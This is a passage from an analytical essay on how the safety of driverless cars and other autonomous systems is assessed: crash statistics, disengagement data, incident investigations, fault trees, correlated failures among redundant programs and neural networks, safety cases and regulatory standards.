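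The 95% reduction in serious crashes can stand in for the missing evidence about deaths only if the same share of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo as for human drivers. For human drivers, dividing the institute's fatal rate by Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes gives a share of about one in ten. For Waymo, the share is apparently two of three. If Waymo's true share were one in ten, two or more of three serious crashes would be fatal only about 3% of the time. The sample is tiny, the pattern was noticed after the fact, and one missing police report could change it. Still, it is a good reason not to treat human deaths multiplied by 0.05 as an estimate.

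More miles will help, but deciding when to stop counting requires care. If no third fatal crash had occurred by about 286 million miles, the chance of seeing two or fewer at the human rate would have fallen to 5%. At its pace in the first half of 2026, about 17 million miles a month, Waymo would have reached that distance in July. But announcing success as soon as the chance falls to 5% is the same mistake as stopping a robot trial as soon as one policy pulls ahead. Another death occurred in August 2026, when a car in Dallas hit a man, who was then thrown into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That crash is not covered by the 271.3 million miles, which were driven earlier and in other cities.

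### Disengagement records

Before cars drove without anyone inside, the main public record of their failures was the disengagement. California makes companies that test automated cars on its roads report each exit from autonomous mode, along with their mileage. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 of these events from four companies, covering December 2017 to November 2019. For each company they fitted the model

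expected disengagements in month t = miles driven in month t × exp(α + βt)

A negative slope β means that disengagements per mile are falling. Waymo's slope was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, with a standard error of 0.011. The slope is therefore 1.9 standard errors below zero, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

This standard error is valid only if monthly counts vary no more than counts of independent events would. The variance of Waymo's counts was 2.03 times as large as that. Disengagements might cluster, for instance, when a company moves its cars to harder streets for a month. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raises it to 0.016 and leaves the slope only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The data are compatible with anything from a 72% fall to a 28% rise in Waymo's disengagement rate over two years.

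| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest disengagement rate, so ranking the companies by raw counts would nearly reverse their ranking by rate. Pan and colleagues conclude that Cruise and Pony AI measurably improved and that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. They add that widening the error range allows for the extra variation but doesn't explain it.

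Even clear trends in takeover rates may not reflect changes in safety. Safety drivers take over when they think something might go wrong, and as Zhao and colleagues pointed out, they sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes fail to take over when they should. Takeover rates also depend on the drivers' instructions. If one company tells its drivers to take over whenever a cyclist wobbles and another tells them to wait, identical software will produce different rates. A company can halve its rate by relaxing the instructions or by testing on quieter roads.

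The safety driver can also cause the failure. In January 2026, an automated car run by May Mobility hit a fire hydrant in Atlanta. Understanding AI reports that the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand resting on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering. Nobody could have foreseen this from a count of disengagements.

A driverless car has no driver to take over, so takeovers can no longer be counted just as the mileage becomes large. The nearest equivalent is remote assistance, in which the car requests information from a remote employee about a confusing scene. But Waymo designed its cars to make these requests, and counting every one as a failure would penalise a car for detecting its own uncertainty.

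### Recalls and failures without a crash

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its robotaxis had been illegally passing stopped school buses. American drivers must stop for a bus with its stop sign out because children may be crossing in front of it. Eleven months later, as Chen reported, NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had worked.

This fault would hardly affect an average crash rate. Suppose the fleet passed 500 stopped buses a year and hit a child once in every 1,000 passes. That would add one injury crash every two years to a record that already contains 183 injury crashes, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%. But a regulator has good reason to treat the fault as serious, because it puts children at risk and the car is breaking the rule that protects them.

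The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If an update cut violations from 1 in 100 school-bus encounters to 1 in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of no violations in the next 100 encounters, and the problem would look solved. Showing that violations are rarer than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without one, by the 3/p rule. Waymo publishes its miles by city but not how often its cars meet a stopped school bus, so nobody outside the company can calculate the violation rate before or after the recall.

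An investigation can also examine the circumstances of a single crash, which a crash rate leaves out. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. According to Understanding AI, Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 before the impact, faster than a human would have. But it was drop-off time, and the car was 40 feet outside a zone with a 15 mile-an-hour limit. Waymo's statistics count the crash as one minor injury, but it is more useful to ask whether the car should have been going 17 miles an hour there.

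Some of Waymo's worst mistakes involved stopping, and many of those are not counted in its crash rates. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell over 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but its comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data do not include vehicles that were not hit. This exclusion is a fair way to match the two sets of records, but it removes a crash that the robotaxi plainly helped to cause.

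Other stops cause no crash but block other vehicles. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such events rarely appear in the data companies must report. In Miami, a car that had reached the edge of its permitted area blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes.

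A change that makes a vehicle safer after one kind of crash can make it more dangerous after another. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then pulled over to the roadside with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise ended its driverless service that October. Two years later in Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI speculates that Waymo had made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of the Cruise case. If so, a precaution against dragging people may have kept the car on the teenager's foot.

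Many vehicles in a fleet can also fail at the same time. In April 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A rate per mile averages such an event over months of uneventful driving. The chance that hundreds of robotaxis stop together matters more than the average rate to a city deciding how many to allow.

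### What other operators disclose

Under the federal order, a company must report a qualifying crash if the automation was running within 30 seconds of the impact. It does not have to report how far its cars drive or how much of that distance is driverless. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that this makes it impossible to know how common crashes are for any operator but Waymo. Companies can also redact their reports. The table shows what was public about some of the main operators in 2026.

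| Operator | Public information on crashes | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Federal reports with narratives | 271.3 million by June 2026, by city |
| Tesla | Federal reports, narratives redacted | About 380,000 by July 2026 |
| Zoox | Federal reports; five injury crashes from August 2025 to mid-March 2026 | No comparable figure |
| May Mobility | Federal reports; two injury crashes in the same period | No comparable figure |
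| Apollo Go (China) | No government data | Over 118 million by February 2026 |

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none between August and the following March. These counts can't be turned into a rate to show improvement, because the July crashes happened when Tesla's Austin robotaxis still had a person on board to supervise, and the 380,000 miles that Electrek reports were unsupervised. Those miles are also too few to show much. At the institute's human rate for Austin, an ordinary driver would average 0.54 injury crashes over that distance and have a 58% chance of having none.

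Zoox's and May Mobility's crashes are public, but their mileage is not. Apollo Go's mileage is public, and its 118 million miles would be enough for a good estimate of its injury-crash rate, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts about robotaxi crashes.

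Jang compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes were counted. However, a smaller share doesn't imply a lower rate. If a company's cars crashed twice as often per mile as human drivers, and half as large a share of their crashes involved a single vehicle, they would have just as many single-vehicle crashes per mile.

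A related method uses the number of times a fleet is hit from behind as a stand-in for mileage. If the two are roughly proportional, the ratio of rear-end crashes in which the fleet's vehicles strike another vehicle to those in which they are struck measures how often they cause such crashes. For human drivers, this ratio is 1. For driverless vehicles in the federal data, it was 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Without Waymo, which dominates the data, it was 0.14, with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45. This is some evidence that other companies' cars also seldom run into the vehicle ahead, provided that they don't get hit unusually often because of how they brake.

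Even Waymo's disclosures are not detailed enough to calculate many crash rates, such as the rate at night. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 26 (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's crash rate was about a third lower at night than by day if half its miles were driven in the dark, but about twice as high if only a quarter were. Waymo must know the actual share, but publishing it would not allow a comparison with human drivers' rates by day and night, because official traffic estimates for these cities are annual totals with no breakdown by hour.

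## Combining component evidence into a safety claim

Few operators have a record like Waymo's. The maker of a new kind of vehicle must estimate its risk from evidence about its parts, then persuade others that the risk is acceptable. Dong and colleagues did this for a small underwater vehicle in a simulated wave tank. The vehicle follows a route, recognises objects such as pipes and gas tanks, inspects them and docks by itself. It must always stay at least a set safe distance from these assets.

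### From a misclassified pipe to a lost safe distance

The analysis starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. For each flow in the system, experts use guide words such as "too late" and "wrong value" to think of ways it could deviate from the design. One flow runs from the object detector to the software that avoids obstacles and plans the path. If the detector misclassifies an object and passes on a wrong value, the vehicle may steer erratically, come too close to the asset, hit it or fail to inspect it. The study lists three mitigations: acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping well away when the vehicle is uncertain.

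A deviation can have several causes and consequences, so Dong and colleagues next traced single chains of events. One chain starts with a misclassified asset and leads through three intermediate events to the loss of safe distance. Each chain becomes a branch of a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures combine to cause one top event. An OR gate means that any one of the failures below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means that all of them must happen. Engineers can calculate the probability of the top event from the component probabilities, or start with a tolerable probability for the top event and divide it among the components.

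A hypothetical allocation shows how this works. Suppose the vehicle may lose its safe distance in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters with an asset, and faults in the thrusters and navigation use up 0.00004 of that. This leaves 0.00006 for misclassification. If a sonar backup keeps the vehicle away in 99% of the encounters where the classifier is wrong, the classifier's failure probability may be as high as

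0.00006 / 0.01 = 0.006

But marine growth might both disguise a pipe and weaken its echo. If the sonar therefore misses 10% of the assets that the classifier gets wrong, the classifier's limit falls to 0.0006.

Dong and colleagues could not supply numbers like these. They give no probabilities for the component failures in their fault tree, no limit for the top event, and no numerical value for the classifier's target, which they leave as a symbol. They suggest basing the top event's limit on how well human divers and remote operators do the same inspections, but acknowledge that data on this may be lacking and urge the industry to collect them. They estimated the classifier's failure probability but had no target to compare it with. The estimate also covers only classification, and the detector's other functions, such as tracking, would each need their own target.

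The classifier's target also depends on how the rest of the system copes with its errors. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a car whose driving policy, the software that decides how to drive, fails more often when perception has failed. In one of its experiments, the policy's failure rate is 0.001 after a perception failure, against 10^−6 or 10^−5 after a correct and timely detection. With the lower of those two values, and perception failing for a share q of hazards, the overall rate is

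0.001q + 0.000001(1 − q)

Perception failures account for 91% of the total if q is 1 in 100, but only 9% if q is 1 in 10,000, in which case a better detector would hardly help. Both values of q are assumptions. Measuring q would take a large number of perception failures, which are rare with a good detector.

### Why probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a car has two separate channels for detecting pedestrians, one with a camera and one with lidar. Each misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car fails only if both miss. If the misses are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. But heavy spray, for example, might defeat both sensors. If a share β of each channel's failures has such a common cause, and p is each channel's failure probability, the probability of a joint failure is about

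βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 5%, the probability that both channels fail together is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000. This is about 50 times higher than if their failures were independent. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would barely change the result, although multiplying the three failure probabilities would give one in a billion. Making every channel ten times as reliable would reduce joint failures only tenfold, unless it also reduced β.

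Engineers cannot estimate β by testing the channels separately. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that engineers have to measure joint failures directly, which takes about as long as testing the whole system. In their example, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true joint rate were once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

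Assuming independence is sometimes reasonable for hardware, since engineers can give each unit its own power supply and housing. The assumption is harder to justify for sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that it holds fairly well for isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. It can fail to hold when software freezes or delays the sensor data before the system combines them, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or displaced sensor.

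### Independently written programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the classic test of independence on ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities worked from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, which ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

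Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from the two universities also failed together, so a common teacher can't explain all the shared failures. Some programmers had made the same geometry mistake, forgetting that three points can lie on a line in more than one order.

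Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and they concluded only that redundancy may help less than it would if failures were independent, not that it is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, while the expected number was 115. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, often because they had calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Changing the programming language or the coding agent did not remove the overlap.

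Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That reduction overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the individual failures. Without that program, a single program would average about 173 failures.

### Correlated errors between neural networks

Both experiments concern faults in written code. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured overlapping errors among neural networks that detect objects in a driving simulator. The table shows the average share of objects per image that every detector in a group got wrong, counting both misses and false detections.

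| Group | Objects that all get wrong |
|---|---|
| One detector (YOLOv8n) | 19.4% |
| The same detector with five camera positions | 9.7% |
| Two similar detectors (YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n) | 14.5% |
| Two dissimilar detectors (FCOS and SSD) | 7.1% |
| Five different detectors | 4.4% |

If errors were independent, the figure would be roughly 4% for either pair. Different designs therefore help, but even the dissimilar pair shares nearly twice as many errors as it would under independence. The figures are also a best case, because they count an object as correct if any detector gets it right, and a car has no way to identify which detector that is. Majority voting among the five detectors raised the standard detection score from 0.522 for the first detector alone to only 0.559, below the 0.588 of the best single detector.

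Failures overlap much more between copies of the same language model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), when at least one of two copies failed a mission, both failed 90% of the time. If both copies fail equally often, about 95% of each one's failures are shared, compared with the 5% assumed for the camera and lidar. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap in all six comparisons, but choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

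Majority voting can also fail when two models give the same wrong answer and outvote a third that is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong, and more agreement between more accurate models. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another than one would expect from their individual scores. However, this agreement rate measures how often two wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong.

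Unanimity isn't a dependable sign of correctness either. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of 32 difficult medical cases, all seven AI systems failed the same 11, and none expressed uncertainty about any case it failed. The cases are deliberately unusual, so 11 in 32 is not an estimate of the failure rate for ordinary patients.

### How much risk is acceptable

Even a complete fault tree needs a limit for its top event. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use to set one. Under British law, operators in some industries must make risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until further measures would cost too much for the risk they remove. If a second sonar costs little and would prevent many collisions, the operator should fit it even if the vehicle is already safer than a diver. To get a numerical limit from this principle, somebody must first decide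 what cost is reasonable.

French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. An assessor can turn this requirement into a number if a comparable system exists and has good records. American regulators apply a similar test to new medical devices. Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers, and researchers have studied targets ranging from equal safety to a hundredfold improvement.

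Philip Koopman, who led the writing of the autonomous-vehicle standard UL 4600, has objected that a better average can hide a worse outcome for some people. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over a given distance, while driverless cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall by half, but pedestrians, who gain nothing from the cars' comfort, face 50% more risk. The average can also hide a new kind of accident, such as a whole fleet stopping on a freeway at once.

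The main reply is that waiting also leads to deaths. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled when to allow driverless cars on the road. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Keeping human drivers is also not a neutral choice, because human driving distributes risk unequally.

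This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't answer the complaint about pedestrians, since the people who would die are not the ones who would be saved. A regulator could add a separate limit for each group, but it would be hard to show that a system meets them. If pedestrians make up a fifth of deaths, showing that their risk is no higher than with human drivers would take about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death. That is five times the distance without any deaths needed to show the same for everyone combined. For a smaller group, such as wheelchair users, a regulator would have to rely on tests of the detector instead. New kinds of accident affect the average only after they have happened, so finding them beforehand requires hazard analysis.

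### What a safety case adds

British law requires nuclear operators to have a safety case. In the version that Dong and colleagues use, an argument links each claim to the narrower claims that support it, and eventually to evidence. Assumptions appear as separate claims that need their own support.

The top claim in the underwater vehicle's safety case is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. This is vague, so the next claim is that it meets all its safety requirements. Meeting them shows that the vehicle is acceptably safe only if they are complete and strict enough, which is another claim to defend. Dividing the overall target among components likewise requires a claim that the fault tree is adequate. Dong and colleagues do not develop the argument for this claim, but readers can see from the safety case where it is missing, which they could not see from a failure probability alone. Farrell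 and colleagues describe a similar use of structured arguments for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables.

Doubt about an assumption limits the numerical claim that depends on it. Suppose a safety case shows that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands if all the assumptions hold, but the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that one of them is false. If nothing is known about the system in that event, the assessor has to allow for it failing every time:

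0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The supportable claim is now one failure in 100 demands, and more testing under the same assumptions would not improve it. The assessor can either reduce the doubt about the assumption or limit how often the system would fail if the assumption is false. A simple backup that kept failures to at most one in 100 demands in that case would improve the claim to about 2 in 10,000, provided the backup was independent of the doubtful assumption.

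### Whether confidence in an argument can be calculated

Some researchers want to calculate confidence in the whole safety case. They assign a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and combine these figures step by step up to the top claim. They often use Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one statement depends on others. The calculation would show an assessor where more evidence would help most.

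In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 such methods. They modified the inventors' own examples and showed that every method could give implausible results. If a method averages its inputs, for instance, ten well-supported claims at 95% and one unsupported claim at zero give 86%, even if the argument fails without the unsupported claim. They also found little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice, since most papers offered one worked example with a reasonable-looking answer.

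Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby began developing Assurance 2.0 in 2020, partly in response to such problems. They give logic priority over numbers. The narrower claims at each step should together guarantee the broader one, and any gap needs an explicit justification. Developers and reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or a step might not follow. For each defeater, they must either answer it, change the argument, or record the remaining doubt and judge whether it is tolerable.

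Bloomfield and Rushby allow probabilities only after the argument is logically sound. One cautious method is then to add up the doubts about the individual claims. If a conclusion follows from five claims and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is no more than 5%, whether or not the doubts are independent. With 50 such claims the limit is 50%, so a long argument needs very well-supported claims.

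This avoids the false precision of the earlier methods, because a missing essential claim counts as a fault in the argument and can't be hidden by averaging. It doesn't fully answer Graydon and Holloway, whose demand for evidence that a method works in practice also applies to Assurance 2.0. The individual 1% figures are still judgements, and the search for defeaters depends on the skill and independence of the people doing it.

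### What rules and standards require

Standards traditionally require failure rates for hardware but accept a careful development process as evidence for software. In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one per billion flight hours. Developers don't have to show by testing that software meets this rate, but they must follow stricter procedures for more critical software. This avoids the impossible tests that Butler and Finelli described but leaves the software's actual failure rate unknown.

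Standards for learning-enabled systems mostly continue this approach. ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera network failing to recognise a person. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 applies to autonomous products more generally. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on machine learning, and the UN rules cover automated driving.

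| Document | Status | Numbers | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | A limit on remaining risk and a validation target, both set by the developer | Hazard analysis; tests in known and unknown scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Measurable requirements for the AI component, with no common failure rate | Control of data, training and testing; a safety argument |
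| UL 4600 | Third edition 2023 | Safety indicators with thresholds set by the developer | A safety case and independent assessment |
| EASA guidance | Second issue 2024; formal proposal November 2025 | Bounds on how much worse a model performs on new data | A controlled process for data, training and verification |
| UN driving rules | Adopted June 2026 | No common failure rate; the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver | Audited safety management, a safety case, tests and reports from operation |

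New UN regulations normally take effect six months or more after adoption, so manufacturers could not have relied on these before about the start of 2027.

Letting developers choose their own limits makes the standards adaptable, but two approved cars may have met quite different targets. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that standards and guidelines offered high-level principles and left concrete methods open to interpretation. ISO/PAS 8800 has since added detail, but no common way to calculate a neural network's failure probability.

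The 2025 National Academies report concludes that learned perception "will never be perfect", and that detection of unfamiliar objects won't be either. Formal proofs don't scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. The report therefore recommends that designers plan for perception errors. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can. A fault tree could count this behaviour as a safeguard, but only if someone measures how often the car detects its own uncertainty.

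The European Union has gone further than most regulators by suggesting a numerical limit. Its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles give an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may argue for another. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the 2013 American rate. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. Approval before launch therefore has to rest on other evidence as well.
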